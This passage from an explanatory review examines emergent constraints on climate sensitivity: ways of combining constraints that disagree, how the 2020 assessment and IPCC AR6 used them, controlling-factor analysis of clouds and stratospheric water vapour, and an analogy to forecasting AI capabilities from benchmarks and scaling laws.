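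Something similar may happen in CMIP. If most groups represent a process in the same simplified way, their models differ only in the strength of that process, and the points fall close to a line even if the real process behaves differently. A tight correlation can therefore mean that the models are too alike. Researchers can test a relationship found in one model's variants on the more diverse CMIP ensemble, but they have no larger set of models on which to test a relationship found in CMIP.

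Perturbed-parameter ensembles can also reveal structural errors. In one model, the settings that best reproduced the Amazon rainforest differed from those that best reproduced Indonesia's, because the fault was in the equations. A structural error could also explain why CMIP6 models fail to match the warming and the satellite trends together, although errors in the forcing could cause this too.

Sanderson and colleagues consider constraints from past trends less vulnerable than most. Past and future trends are responses to the same gradual forcing, so a model that warms too fast now will probably continue to do so, whatever the reason. These constraints are still vulnerable to an omission that distorts the link between past and future in most models, such as a forcing that is missing from one of the two periods or a feedback that changes with the state of the climate. The pattern effect comes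 close to being such a feedback.

An extreme case would be a tipping point, a threshold beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet or a forest, changes abruptly or irreversibly. Suppose a large store of carbon becomes unstable after 3 K of warming, and no model includes this. Past and future warming would still correlate across the models, and today's observations would show no sign of the threshold. The constrained estimate of warming could be accurate below 3 K and far too low above it. If only a few models included the threshold, they would appear as outliers, and a researcher might remove them to improve the fit.

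More observations of X do not correct errors of this kind. Sanderson and colleagues recommend testing models against several observations at once and supporting any constraint with evidence that does not depend on the same modelling assumptions.

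## Combining constraints that disagree

Different constraints on ECS give different estimates. Williamson and colleagues report that constraints based on clouds tend to give 3.5 to 4.1 K. Temperature-based constraints tend to give lower values, such as the 2.8 K that Cox and colleagues obtained from temperature variability. The original Hadley cell constraint gave 2.5 K, and two constraints based on the last ice age gave 2.3 and 3.1 K.

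The ice-age constraints use the Last Glacial Maximum, about 19,000 to 23,000 years ago, when the air held less carbon dioxide and ice sheets were much larger. More sensitive models should cool more under those conditions, so the predictor is the amount of cooling, which researchers estimate from geological evidence. Recent aerosol pollution and the recent pattern of ocean warming cannot distort this comparison. However, Williamson and colleagues consider both the model simulations and the geological temperature estimates very uncertain, and it is unclear how well cooling in a climate with large ice sheets represents warming caused by carbon dioxide.

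### Why a simple average is too confident

Steven Sherwood, who had proposed the mixing indices in 2014, later led a team of 25 scientists in a broad review of climate sensitivity. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) recalculated 17 constraints from present-day climate, using the same models and the same kind of regression for all of them. The best estimates ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 K, with an average of 3.60 K and a standard deviation of 0.42 K.

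The 17 estimates are not independent, because the constraints use many of the same models and because, as Caldwell and colleagues found, most of the predictors are related to ECS through the same shortwave cloud feedback. If the estimates were independent, the error of their average would be 0.42/√17, or 0.10 K. That would put ECS at 3.6 ± 0.1 K, a far narrower range than anyone believes.

The estimates also agree more closely than independent estimates should. In Schlund and colleagues' tests on CMIP5, a typical constraint had an error of about 0.7 K, so independent estimates would scatter by about that much. Part of the agreement comes from the regression, which pulls estimates from weak constraints towards the models' average. Shared errors probably explain some of the rest.

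A short example shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose that each constraint has an error of σ = 0.6 K, and that the errors of any two constraints have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average of n constraints is

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

| Correlation between errors | Two constraints | Four constraints | Unlimited constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 K | 0.30 K | 0 K |
| 0.5 | 0.52 K | 0.47 K | 0.42 K |
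| 0.8 | 0.57 K | 0.55 K | 0.54 K |

A second constraint reduces the uncertainty by 29% if its errors are independent of the first's, but by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, adding more constraints could not bring the total reduction above 11%.

Correlated errors also make disagreement harder to attribute to chance. Suppose two of these constraints give 3.0 and 3.8 K. If their errors are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.85 K, so a gap of 0.8 K is unremarkable. If the correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation is only 0.38 K, and the gap is more than twice that. The published constraints rely on relationships that are highly correlated across the models but give different values of ECS, so Williamson and colleagues suspect that some of the measurements are biased or that the real climate does not respond as the models do, problems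 that averaging the constraints would hide.

### Bretherton and Caldwell's method

Christopher Bretherton and Peter Caldwell (2020) developed a way to combine constraints while allowing for their overlap. They applied it to 11 published constraints.

The method treats ECS and all the predictors as one joint normal distribution. Each model is a sample from it, and the ensemble supplies the averages, the spreads and the correlation between every pair of quantities. The observed values of the predictors are then inserted, which leaves a narrower normal distribution for ECS. If every quantity is expressed as a number of standard deviations from the models' average, and the observations are exact, the result is

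mean = rᵀR⁻¹x

variance = 1 − rᵀR⁻¹r

Here x is the list of observed predictors, r is the list of their correlations with ECS, and R is the table of correlations among the predictors. R⁻¹, the inverse of that table, reduces the weight given to predictors that carry overlapping information. With a single predictor, the formulas become rx and 1 − r², the ordinary regression line and the variance around it. The full method adds uncertainty for measurement errors and the small number of models.

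Bretherton and Caldwell used two versions. Method C, for "correlated", keeps the whole table R. With 11 predictors, R contains 55 separate correlations, which is a lot to estimate from a few dozen models. The method can also fail when predictors are too strongly correlated. For example, if one constraint gives 3.0 ± 0.5 K, another gives 3.8 ± 0.8 K, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the statistically optimal weights are 1.28 and −0.28. The combined estimate is then about 2.8 K, lower than both. This is correct if the correlation is exactly right, but a small error in the correlation can change the weights greatly. Bretherton and Caldwell therefore used regularization, a mathematical adjustment that keeps such calculations stable.

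Method U, for "uncorrelated", assumes that the predictors are related to each other only because each is related to ECS. Williamson and colleagues explain that it was meant for a smaller set of constraints regarded as confirmed, where overlap matters less. Each constraint then contributes separately, and with exact observations and a large ensemble the combined standard deviation σ follows from

1/σ² = (1/σ_Y²) [1 + α² Σ r_i² / (1 − r_i²)]

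where σ_Y is the models' spread in ECS and r_i is the correlation of predictor i with ECS. The fraction is the ratio of explained to unexplained variance. The factor α² is Bretherton and Caldwell's allowance for overconfidence. It is 1 if the researcher trusts the correlations as they stand, and lower otherwise.

If the models' spread in ECS is 0.74 K, as in CMIP5, and two predictors each have a correlation of 0.7 with ECS, one predictor alone narrows the spread to 0.53 K and both together narrow it to 0.43 K. With an α² of 0.5, both together narrow it only to 0.53 K, so the allowance for overconfidence cancels the benefit of the second constraint.

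Method C with no allowance for overconfidence gave an ECS of 4.1 ± 0.8 K, and Method U with a large allowance gave 4.0 ± 1.3 K. The ± values are two standard deviations, so each range covers about 95% of the probability.

The two central estimates are almost the same because most of the 11 constraints point to an ECS above the models' average. Neither version can correct an error that all the models share, since the correlations come from those models. The allowance for overconfidence widens the range and moves the estimate towards the models' average, which may be wrong. This allowance is also the same for every constraint, whereas Williamson and Sansom make the added uncertainty depend on confidence in the physics behind each relationship.

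### Brient's weighted histogram

Florent Brient (2020) used a simpler method. It places a bell curve around each constraint's best estimate, gives more weight to constraints with smaller errors, and adds the curves to produce a smoothed histogram of the published estimates.

Williamson and colleagues point out that the width of the bell curves is a subjective choice and that the method doesn't account for how closely the constraints are related. They also note that its uncertainty cannot shrink as independent evidence accumulates. Ten independent constraints that each gave 3.5 ± 0.6 K should together give 3.5 ± 0.2 K, but adding their curves still gives 3.5 ± 0.6 K.

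The histogram's one advantage is that it widens when constraints disagree. If one constraint gives 3.0 ± 0.5 K and another gives 4.0 ± 0.5 K, adding the curves gives 3.5 ± 0.7 K. Combining them as independent evidence gives 3.5 ± 0.35 K, and the error would still be 0.35 K if the two estimates were 3 K apart. Brient concluded from the disagreement that emergent constraints could not yet narrow the range of ECS significantly, and proposed weighting them by how well researchers understand their physics.

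### Pairing a cold climate with a warm one

Another approach is to choose constraints that are unlikely to share errors. Renoult and colleagues combined constraints from the Last Glacial Maximum and a warm period in the Pliocene, about 3 million years ago. They used the result of one constraint as the prior for the other, which is valid only if the two are independent. They argued that the models' errors should be roughly independent because different processes dominate the temperature change in the two climates.

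The combined estimate was 2.5 K, with a 5 to 95% range of 0.8 to 4.0 K. This is lower than the cloud-based estimates, but the range includes many of them. The two constraints are only approximately independent, because an error in how a model simulates tropical clouds could affect both climates.

### How the 2020 assessment used emergent constraints

Sherwood and colleagues based their main estimate on three lines of evidence: the physics of individual feedbacks, warming since the 19th century, and past climates. They combined these using Bayes' theorem and obtained a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 K, with a median of 3.1 K. They left emergent constraints from present-day climate out of this calculation and added them only in a separate test.

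For the test, they treated the 17 constraints as evidence about λ, the extra energy lost to space for each degree of warming, because the predictors are more closely related to feedbacks than to ECS. The average λ was 1.01 watts per square metre per degree. Excluding the constraints that failed Caldwell and colleagues' tests changed the average by no more than 0.05.

The 17 estimates of λ had a standard deviation of only 0.14, but Sherwood and colleagues assigned the combined evidence an uncertainty of 0.6, partly because researchers may have chosen the details of their predictors, consciously or not, to strengthen the correlation. Each constraint also assumes that the models correctly represent everything else that affects λ, and few of the mechanisms had been verified. With a forcing of 4 watts per square metre, a λ of 1.01 ± 0.6 corresponds to an ECS between about 2.5 and 10 K, so the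 evidence counts against low values but hardly limits high ones.

Adding the evidence from emergent constraints as if it were fully independent moved the 66% range from 2.6–3.9 K to 2.7–4.0 K. The team chose this assumption to show the largest effect the constraints could have, which was only 0.1 K at each end of the range. Changing the prior to treat all values of climate sensitivity as equally likely had a larger effect, giving a range of 2.8–4.5 K.

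They gave three reasons for leaving the constraints out of the main estimate. Many had not passed tests of their mechanism or of whether they held in a different set of models. The constraints might also repeat evidence already included, because the feedback estimates used some of the same models and observations of tropical low clouds. And the team had found no established way to combine the constraints, so they chose the uncertainty of 0.6 ad hoc.

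The assessment also tested for shared errors among its main lines of evidence. The pattern of ocean warming affects both the feedback estimates and the estimates from historical warming, so the team modelled it as an error common to the two. With those two lines alone, the 90% range for climate sensitivity was 2.2 to 6.9 K if they were independent, and 2.1 to 7.4 K with the shared error. The effect was small because the shared error had a standard deviation of only 0.21, compared with total uncertainties of 0.44 and 0.55, which implies a correlation of about 0.2. Constraints based on the same clouds in the same models could easily have a much higher correlation.

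### How the IPCC used them

The sensitivity chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, *AR6 WGI Chapter 07* (2021), gave emergent constraints a more formal role by listing them as a fourth line of evidence, alongside process understanding, the instrumental record and past climates. But it used only those based on global or near-global temperature or the global energy budget.

The chapter set aside the constraints based on low clouds, which gave median estimates of 3.5 to 4 K, because they assume that every other feedback in the models is unbiased. The models might lack a feedback from anvil clouds, the spreading tops of tropical storms. If these shrink as the climate warms, more infrared radiation escapes to space and the warming is smaller. The chapter therefore treated the low-cloud constraints as evidence that low clouds amplify warming, rather than as estimates of ECS. It also set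 aside Ψ, the temperature variability predictor, because of the disputes over detrending and the deep ocean.

The chapter listed seven studies that it did use:

| Observation | Best estimate of ECS | Published range |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo | 2.4 K | 1.7 to 4.1 K |
| Short-term changes in the energy budget and the temperature of the middle troposphere | 3.3 K | 2.4 to 4.5 K |
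| Tropical ocean temperatures at the Last Glacial Maximum | 2.5 K | 1.3 to 4.2 K |
| Tropical ocean temperatures in the Pliocene | not given | 1.9 to 3.7 K |
| Warming since the 1970s, using CMIP5 | 2.83 K | 1.72 to 4.12 K |
| Warming since the 1970s, using CMIP6 | 2.6 K | 1.5 to 4.0 K |
| Last Glacial Maximum and Pliocene combined | 2.5 K | 0.8 to 4.0 K |

The energy budget study gives a 66% range, and the others give 90% ranges. The seven studies are not independent evidence, because three use the same two past climates and two use much the same recent warming. Estimates based on that warming are more likely than not too low, according to the chapter.

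The IPCC did not combine these studies statistically, because they reused many of the same models and the method was not mature enough to rule out systematic biases. Instead, it widened the ECS range by judgement to 1.5–5 K, to which it assigned a probability of at least 90% based on emergent constraints alone, even though several individual studies had upper limits near 4 K.

Emergent constraints supplied the upper limit of 5 K for the final 90% range of 2 to 5 K, because the other lines of evidence were individually less restrictive at the high end. The limits of the final 66% range, 2.5 and 4 K, lie about halfway between the best estimate of 3 K and the limits of the 90% range. According to the chapter, however, combining the other lines alone also gave an upper limit close to 5 K, so the final range did not depend on emergent constraints.

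The two assessments used largely different constraints. The 17 that Sherwood and colleagues tested averaged 3.6 K, while the best estimates the IPCC used were between 2.4 and 3.3 K. Both assessments still arrived at an ECS of about 3 K, mainly because other evidence determined the result.

### The arguments for high and low sensitivity

The argument for a high ECS rests on varied observations. Sherwood and colleagues note that all 17 best estimates were at least 2.8 K, although the predictors differed widely. Low-cloud constraints often make values below 3 K look unlikely. An ECS near or below 2 K would also require clouds overall to reduce warming, but several kinds of evidence indicate that they amplify it.

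Nic Lewis, whose own estimates of sensitivity are among the lowest, disputes the cloud-based constraints. Lewis (2018), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity*, examined the four that Caldwell and colleagues had judged credible, all of which favoured the upper half of the CMIP5 range, 3.4 to 4.7 K. The last part of the series, *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity in global models. Part III*, described even the strongest two as only "potentially credible". The other two are weaker, each explaining only about 15% of the variance in ECS. The IPCC's objection applies to all four, because a constraint on low clouds cannot reveal an error in another feedback.

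The argument for a low ECS relies on the observed energy budget, with less use of climate models. If feedbacks stay constant, then

ECS = Q₂ₓ ΔT / (ΔQ − ΔN)

where ΔT is the warming since the 19th century, ΔQ is the rise in forcing and ΔN is the rise in the energy imbalance. Lewis and the climatologist Judith Curry used a forcing from doubled carbon dioxide of 3.8, a warming of 0.8 K, a ΔQ of 2.5 and a ΔN of 0.5. This gives 3.8 × 0.8 / 2.0, or 1.5 K, and their 90% range was 1.05 to 2.45 K.

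Sherwood and colleagues applied the same formula to nearly the same period, using a warming of 1.03 K and a ΔQ of only 1.83, which was low mainly because they assumed stronger aerosol cooling. Their median ECS was 3.1 K, with a 90% range of 1.9 to 14.4 K. Using the weaker aerosol cooling from the IPCC's 2013 report reduced the median to 2.5 K. The energy budget therefore gives a low ECS only if aerosol cooling has been weak and feedbacks will not change as the pattern of ocean warming changes. The cloud-based constraints don't depend on these conditions, but they are reliable only if the models simulate all other feedbacks correctly. Neither argument excludes an ECS near 3 K.

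### When modellers aim for the published answer

A published constraint can influence the next generation of models. If modellers use it to find and correct a faulty process, the models should become more accurate. Williamson and colleagues recommend doing this for well-established constraints. But modelling groups might also adjust their models, consciously or not, to keep their projections within the published range and avoid departing from the consensus.

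This would remove the differences between models that the method needs. Suppose that a predictor has a correlation of 0.8 with ECS, and that modellers then halve its spread while everything else that affects ECS stays the same. The share of variance explained falls from 0.64 to

0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31

and the correlation falls to 0.55. The physical relationship is as strong as before, but a retest would make it look much weaker.

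Adjusting the result can also introduce new errors. Williamson and colleagues give the example of adding the nitrogen cycle to a model, which can reduce the carbon that plants store in future because they run short of nitrogen. If modellers wanted to match an earlier constraint obtained mostly from models without nitrogen, they might make plants respond too strongly to carbon dioxide, and the new models would then agree with the old estimate for the wrong reason.

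That agreement could also mislead anyone combining evidence. Williamson and colleagues suggest that Bretherton and Caldwell's methods could combine results from two generations of models, perhaps with more weight on the newer one. If modellers had adjusted the newer models to match a constraint from the older ones, combining the results would count the same evidence twice.

Williamson and colleagues had not encountered this problem by 2020. The spread in both ECS and TCR was wider in CMIP6 than in the previous generation of models, as Boardman and colleagues note, so modellers had evidently not converged on the published values.

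## Learning the relationship from observations instead of one correlation

Every method of combining constraints starts from correlations across a few dozen models. Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025), in *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, argue for learning relationships from month-to-month variations instead and testing them against the models' simulated futures.

They have three complaints about emergent constraints. X and Y are usually different quantities, so the link between them is indirect, and adjusting a model to improve X won't necessarily improve its Y. A single number is also unlikely to capture why such complex models disagree. Finally, data mining turns up correlations that arose by chance. These complaints apply to most constraints on ECS, but largely not to the snow constraint.

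Controlling-factor analysis is an alternative to relying on one correlation across models. Researchers learn from observations how a quantity such as cloudiness responds to its local drivers, then apply that response to the changes in those drivers that climate models project. Because the method can use every month of a record instead of one point per model, it can handle many more predictors.

### From monthly weather to a cloud feedback

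Researchers had already used this method on particular regions of low cloud, usually with fewer than ten drivers. Ceppi and Nowack (2021), in *Observational evidence that cloud feedback amplifies global warming*, extended it to all clouds worldwide. Their analysis has four steps.

1. Choose the drivers. They used surface temperature, the strength of the inversion (a layer of warm air that caps the cooler air below it), relative humidity at two heights, and the speed at which air rises or sinks.
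2. Learn the response. For each box of a global grid, they related the clouds' effect on sunlight and infrared radiation to the drivers, using 235 months of satellite data from 2000 to 2019 and reconstructions of the weather.
3. Apply the response to a warmer climate. They took the change in each driver per degree of global warming from model runs with quadrupled carbon dioxide, and multiplied it by the learned response.
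4. Add up the results for sunlight and infrared and average them over the globe. This gives the cloud feedback.

In each box, the second step fits the equation

C = Σ θ_i d_i

where C is the departure of the clouds' radiative effect from its average, d_i is the departure of driver i, and θ_i is the response to that driver.

Clouds depend on the weather around them as well as on conditions directly below, so Ceppi and Nowack included each driver's value in up to 231 surrounding boxes. With five drivers, that makes 1,155 values of θ to estimate from 235 months. Ordinary least squares fails here because countless sets of values would fit the data perfectly, noise included. They used ridge regression instead, which minimizes

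Σ_t (C_t − Σ_i θ_i d_i,t)² + α Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the usual squared error, summed over the months t. The second term penalizes large responses, and α determines how heavily. Ceppi and Nowack chose α by repeatedly leaving out a fifth of the data and checking how well a fit to the rest predicted that fifth.

To see why the penalty helps, suppose that two neighbouring boxes always warm together, and that C rises by 1 unit when both warm by 1 degree. Responses of 0.5 and 0.5 fit this perfectly, but so do 10 and −9. If the first box later warms by 2 degrees and the second by 1, the first pair predicts a rise of 1.5 units and the second pair a rise of 11. Ridge regression favours the first pair because its responses are smaller in magnitude.

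For the third step, Ceppi and Nowack used only surface temperature and inversion strength, which account for most of the clouds' response to warming. They had included the other drivers to separate the effects of these two from those of humidity and air motion, which vary along with them. Suppose, for example, that clouds in one box let in 1.0 watt per square metre more for each degree of local warming, and 0.8 less for each degree the inversion strengthens. If the box warms by 0.9 degrees per degree of global warming and the inversion strengthens by 0.2 degrees, the local feedback is 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.74 watts per square metre per degree.

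### Letting a climate model play the part of the Earth

Researchers cannot tell from the satellite record whether a response learned from monthly variations still holds after several degrees of warming, so they check with a perfect-model test, in which one climate model stands in for the Earth. They learn the response from about 20 years of the model's simulated present-day climate, use it to predict the model's cloud feedback, and compare the prediction with the feedback in the same model's run with quadrupled carbon dioxide.

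Ceppi and Nowack did this for 52 models from CMIP5 and CMIP6. The predicted and actual feedbacks had a correlation of 0.87 and lay close to the line where the two are equal. The correlation was higher for sunlight (0.87) than for infrared (0.68). Even with a correlation of 0.87, the typical prediction error is about half the standard deviation across models, so the constrained range has to include this error.

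The test is stricter than checking a correlation across models, because the regression for each model doesn't use that model's simulated future. Researchers can still weaken the test through their choice of drivers and region. In a later study of low clouds, Ceppi's team chose the drivers and region that gave the best predictions for simulations with quadrupled carbon dioxide, so those simulations were no longer an independent test.

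To estimate the real Earth's cloud feedback, Ceppi and Nowack combined four sets of responses learned from observations, one for each weather reconstruction, with the driver changes from all 52 models. After including the prediction error, they estimated the feedback at 0.43 ± 0.35 watts per square metre per degree (90% range). This range is 35% narrower than the one in Sherwood and colleagues' 2020 assessment, and it implies a probability of less than 2.5% that clouds reduce warming overall.

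The central estimate almost equals the models' average of 0.42, but the contributions from sunlight and infrared differ. The estimates from observations are 0.35 for sunlight and 0.14 for infrared, whereas the models average 0.01 and 0.41. The uncertainties are wide enough to include the models' values, but the models may have the right total with the wrong contributions from each.

Ceppi and Nowack also estimated ECS at 3.2 K, with a 66% range of 2.6 to 4.2 K and a 90% range of 2.3 to 5.2 K. To get this estimate, they regressed −1/ECS on the predicted cloud feedback across the 52 models, with a correlation of 0.71. This regression is an ordinary emergent relationship. It relies on the models for every other feedback, which is the weakness the IPCC identified in low-cloud constraints.

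### Water vapour in the stratosphere

*Response of stratospheric water vapour to warming constrained by satellite observations* (Nowack, Ceppi and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the stratosphere, the dry layer above the troposphere. Air enters the stratosphere mainly through a very cold region over the tropics, where most of the air's water freezes out. If that region warms, more vapour gets through, which adds to surface warming and slows the recovery of the ozone layer. When carbon dioxide quadruples, stratospheric water vapour barely increases in some models and more than triples in others.

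The team used 315 months of satellite data from 1990 to 2020. Their predictors were temperatures at five heights between 60°N and 60°S, in the same month and the two before it, totaling 25,920 values. They selected the configuration that best predicted historical data left out of the fit, then tested it under quadrupled carbon dioxide. Many of the 61 available models had too little variability to fit the regression, so they ran the perfect-model test on 27 and found a correlation of 0.90.

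The method worked in much warmer climates only after the team replaced the amount of water vapour with its logarithm. The amount of vapour that air can hold rises roughly exponentially with temperature. If each degree adds 15%, for example, ten degrees multiply the amount by about four, but extending a straight line from the first degree gives a factor of only 2.5. Taking the logarithm turns the curve into a nearly straight line, which is safer to extend.

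The constrained increase in stratospheric water vapour was 0.31 ± 0.39 parts per million for each degree of global warming (90% range), compared with 0.08 to 1.41 across the models. Thirteen of the 61 models exceeded the constraint's 97.5th percentile. The constraint has a modest effect on estimates of global warming, because it lowers the upper end of the water vapour feedback from the stratosphere by only about 0.05 watts per square metre per degree.

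### What the method still takes from the models

Controlling-factor analysis assumes that the learned response still holds as the climate warms, which is not true for some feedbacks. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a benchmark for climate models, includes a check on how much more infrared radiation escapes through clear skies as the planet warms. It calculates this from runs with quadrupled carbon dioxide, because a regression on monthly variations in the historical period mostly reflects a different quantity, how tropical sea temperature and water vapour vary together.

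A hidden confounder, a variable that affects both the drivers and the clouds, can also bias the regression. If its influence changes with warming, the learned response will no longer apply. Nowack and Watson-Parris point out that this should show up as poor predictions in the perfect-model test. But the test can't detect a confounder that none of the models simulate.

The changes in the drivers also come from the models, and the observations do not correct them. Most models have simulated the wrong pattern of ocean warming in recent decades. If their future pattern is also wrong, even a perfectly measured cloud response will give the wrong feedback. *Spatial Controls of Lower Tropospheric Stability* (2025) suggests examining this by applying the regression to observed or otherwise plausible patterns of warming instead of the simulated ones.

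In the published review of *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, an anonymous referee argued that the method requires the "same leap of faith" as an emergent constraint. The link between temperature and stratospheric water vapour is well established for variations over a decade or less. Over a century, changes in storms or background aerosols could alter that link, and only the models indicate that they won't. The one real difference the referee saw is that researchers cannot choose the observable quantity and the future response separately.

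Nowack and Watson-Parris accept in the final version that both approaches depend on trusting the ensemble, and they describe emergent constraints as valuable starting points that controlling-factor analysis might help validate. Their case for the new method is still persuasive on the third complaint, because a chance correlation is unlikely to predict the futures of dozens of models. Their case is weaker on structural error, which can affect both the test and the projected drivers.

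They also propose protecting future tests from tuning, for example by having modelling groups agree not to tune their models to any data after 2005. This would leave about two decades of observations for independent evaluation.

### Aerosols as the hard case

Cloud droplets form on aerosol particles, so pollution can make clouds brighter. To calculate how much this has offset greenhouse warming, researchers need to know what clouds were like in the cleaner air before industrialization. Nobody observed those clouds, so researchers have to extrapolate from a relationship measured in today's air. Nowack and Watson-Parris use this problem to show where learning from observations can fail.

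The relationship between particle number and cloud brightness is curved. Suppose, with invented figures, that clouds brighten by one unit each time the number of particles doubles, and that observations cover 200 to 400 particles per cubic centimetre. A straight line fits well over that range, and it predicts that clouds at 50 particles would be 0.75 units dimmer than at 200. They would actually be 2 units dimmer, because 50 must double twice to reach 200. A flexible curve fitted to the same data could make different errors outside the observed range.

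Weather is also a confounder, because rain both removes particles from the air and changes the clouds. Nowack and Watson-Parris recommend looking for observations in unusually clean air and using known physics to choose the shape of the curve, as with the logarithm for water vapour.

The problem is easier over a period with continuous satellite observations. In *Emerging low-cloud feedback and adjustment in global satellite observations*, Ceppi, Wilson Kemsley and colleagues (2025) studied the decline in low cloud from mid-2003 to mid-2024, which increased absorbed sunlight by 0.22 watts per square metre per decade, half as much as the growth in Earth's energy imbalance. Of this 0.22, they attributed 0.09 to cloud feedback, 0.05 to the direct effect of greenhouse gases on clouds, 0.03 to falling aerosol pollution and 0.01 to natural variability, with the rest unexplained. When they tested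 the method by treating the output of eight climate models as observations, the reconstructed trends had a correlation of 0.96 with the models' actual trends.

The aerosol contribution has an uncertainty of 0.03, as large as the estimate itself, and the uncertainty for natural variability is about 0.08. The total trend was within the range that climate models simulate, though towards the upper end. Low clouds are therefore probably not the main reason many models underestimate the growth in the imbalance.

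### A higher estimate in 2026

*Recent Cloud Controlling Factor Analyses Indicate Higher Climate Sensitivity* (Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi, 2026) analysed high and low clouds separately, with drivers suited to each. The perfect-model test gave a correlation of 0.82 across 16 models. The estimated cloud feedback, 0.64 ± 0.32 watts per square metre per degree, is about 50% higher than the 2021 estimate. Wilson Kemsley and colleagues suggest the increase may be due to different models, different satellite data or the use of all the drivers in the projection. The two ranges overlap widely, but the shift is more than half the uncertainty stated in 2021.

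They then converted the feedback into ECS in several ways:

| Method | Best estimate of ECS | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Regression across 16 models | 4.92 K | 3.42 to 6.42 K |
| Bretherton and Caldwell's Method U, 16 models | 4.63 K | 3.17 to 6.09 K |
| Joint normal distribution, 46 models | 3.70 K | 2.22 to 5.18 K |
| Sherwood and colleagues' framework, with other evidence | 3.35 K | 2.46 to 4.98 K |

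The first two estimates are high partly because the 16 models average an ECS of 4.06 K, compared with 3.48 K for the 46. The last estimate is the most credible, because it also uses evidence from past climates and historical warming. It is 0.24 K higher than the 2020 assessment's result, and its range is slightly wider even though the cloud feedback is less uncertain. A stronger cloud feedback lowers λ, which makes ECS more sensitive to the remaining uncertainty.

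### Seasons as a test for machine-learned emulators

Some researchers now train machine-learning programs, called emulators, to reproduce all or part of a climate model with much less computation. An emulator trained on today's climate may fail in a warmer one. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, May 2026) proposes checking for this by training an emulator on one season and testing it on another. The idea of using the seasons comes from emergent constraints.

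To check whether seasons are a fair substitute for climate change, the team trained up to 200 small neural networks to predict monthly rainfall. They trained each network on the cooler season and tested it on the warmer one, and separately trained it on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the networks with smaller errors in the seasonal test also had smaller errors in the test across decades. The team then trained seven existing emulator designs on single seasons of simulated data. The emulators' errors generally grew as the test season differed more from the training season.

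This is an emergent relationship too, with neural networks in place of climate models. It covers one simple task and about 40 years of warming. The seasonal test was unreliable where the climate had changed too little to separate good networks from bad ones. Seasonal predictors also have a mixed record in climate science. The snow constraint survived retesting, but the seasonal temperature cycle failed as a predictor of ECS.

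## Extrapolating from current AI models to later ones

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) face a problem similar to that of climate scientists. They want to predict what an AI model that nobody has built yet could do, such as how long a task it could finish on its own or whether it could break into a company's network. They have test results for dozens of earlier models, and they look for a pattern in those results that extends to the next one.

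The parts of an emergent constraint have rough counterparts in this work:

| | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| One point on the plot | A climate model | A released AI model |
| Predictor X | A measurable feature of today's climate | Training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training), a benchmark score or the release date |
| Target Y | Warming after carbon dioxide doubles | An ability or tendency of a stronger model |
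| What the line has to hold for | The real Earth | A model that does not exist yet |
| When Y becomes known | After decades or centuries | Often within months |

The main difference is that climate models simulate the Earth, whereas current AI models are earlier members of the class that the forecaster wants to predict, often from the same companies. AI forecasters therefore have to assume that the fitted line continues past its last point, rather than that a line fitted to simulations also holds for the real thing. The Earth's X should fall well inside the range of the climate models, but a stronger AI model usually lies beyond the range of the existing ones. The standard formula for prediction error accounts for some of the extra uncertainty from extrapolating, but only if the relationship stays linear.

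The next AI model also depends on decisions that its developers have yet to make, and a forecast may influence some of them, whereas published estimates of the Earth's climate sensitivity don't affect its value.

However, AI forecasters soon find out whether they were right, as hurricane forecasters do, and can learn from their record which predictors work.

The choice of X determines what kind of forecast is possible. Companies plan training compute and release dates, so forecasters can estimate these before a model exists. A benchmark score is available only after somebody tests the finished model. A cheap benchmark can still be useful then if it predicts the result of an expensive or dangerous test. This use is the closest to an emergent constraint, because the forecaster has measured X rather than estimated it.

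### Predicting hard tasks from easy benchmarks

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's performance changes with the resources used to train it. Researchers usually find one by training many models of different sizes, which is expensive. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 public models instead.

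The difficulty was that companies train their models differently, so the same compute yields different abilities. The team found that a few underlying dimensions of capability account for performance on many benchmarks, and that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. With a single dimension S, the relationship has two parts:

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bS

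C is training compute, and θ_f and ν_f are constants for model family f. In the second line, p is the success rate on a harder task, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The constants a and b are the same for every family, so models from different companies can lie on the same line.

As an invented example, suppose a is −4 and b is 1. Models with an S of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 then solve 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50% and 73% of the hard tasks. A plot of success rates would show almost nothing and then a sudden rise, but the log-odds increase by the same amount with each step in S, so a forecaster could predict the strong models' success rates from those of the weak ones.

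Ruan and colleagues tested this by fitting the relationship to weaker models and using it to predict the results of stronger models they had held out. Several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed a smooth S-shaped curve. Simple benchmarks also predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. This is a stricter test than most climate constraints have faced, because the relationship fitted to the weaker models had to predict the stronger models' results. But the stronger models were already public when the team did the work, and they predate the large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that developers began using for reasoning in late 2024.

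### Two scales for general capability

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long trend because models soon reach its maximum score. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* adds that benchmarks hard enough to challenge much later models don't exist yet, so nobody can forecast those models' scores on them. Two research groups have therefore built scales that connect easy tests to hard ones.

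The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. The usual tool for this is item-response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. It jointly estimates a capability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a third model that shares benchmarks with each.

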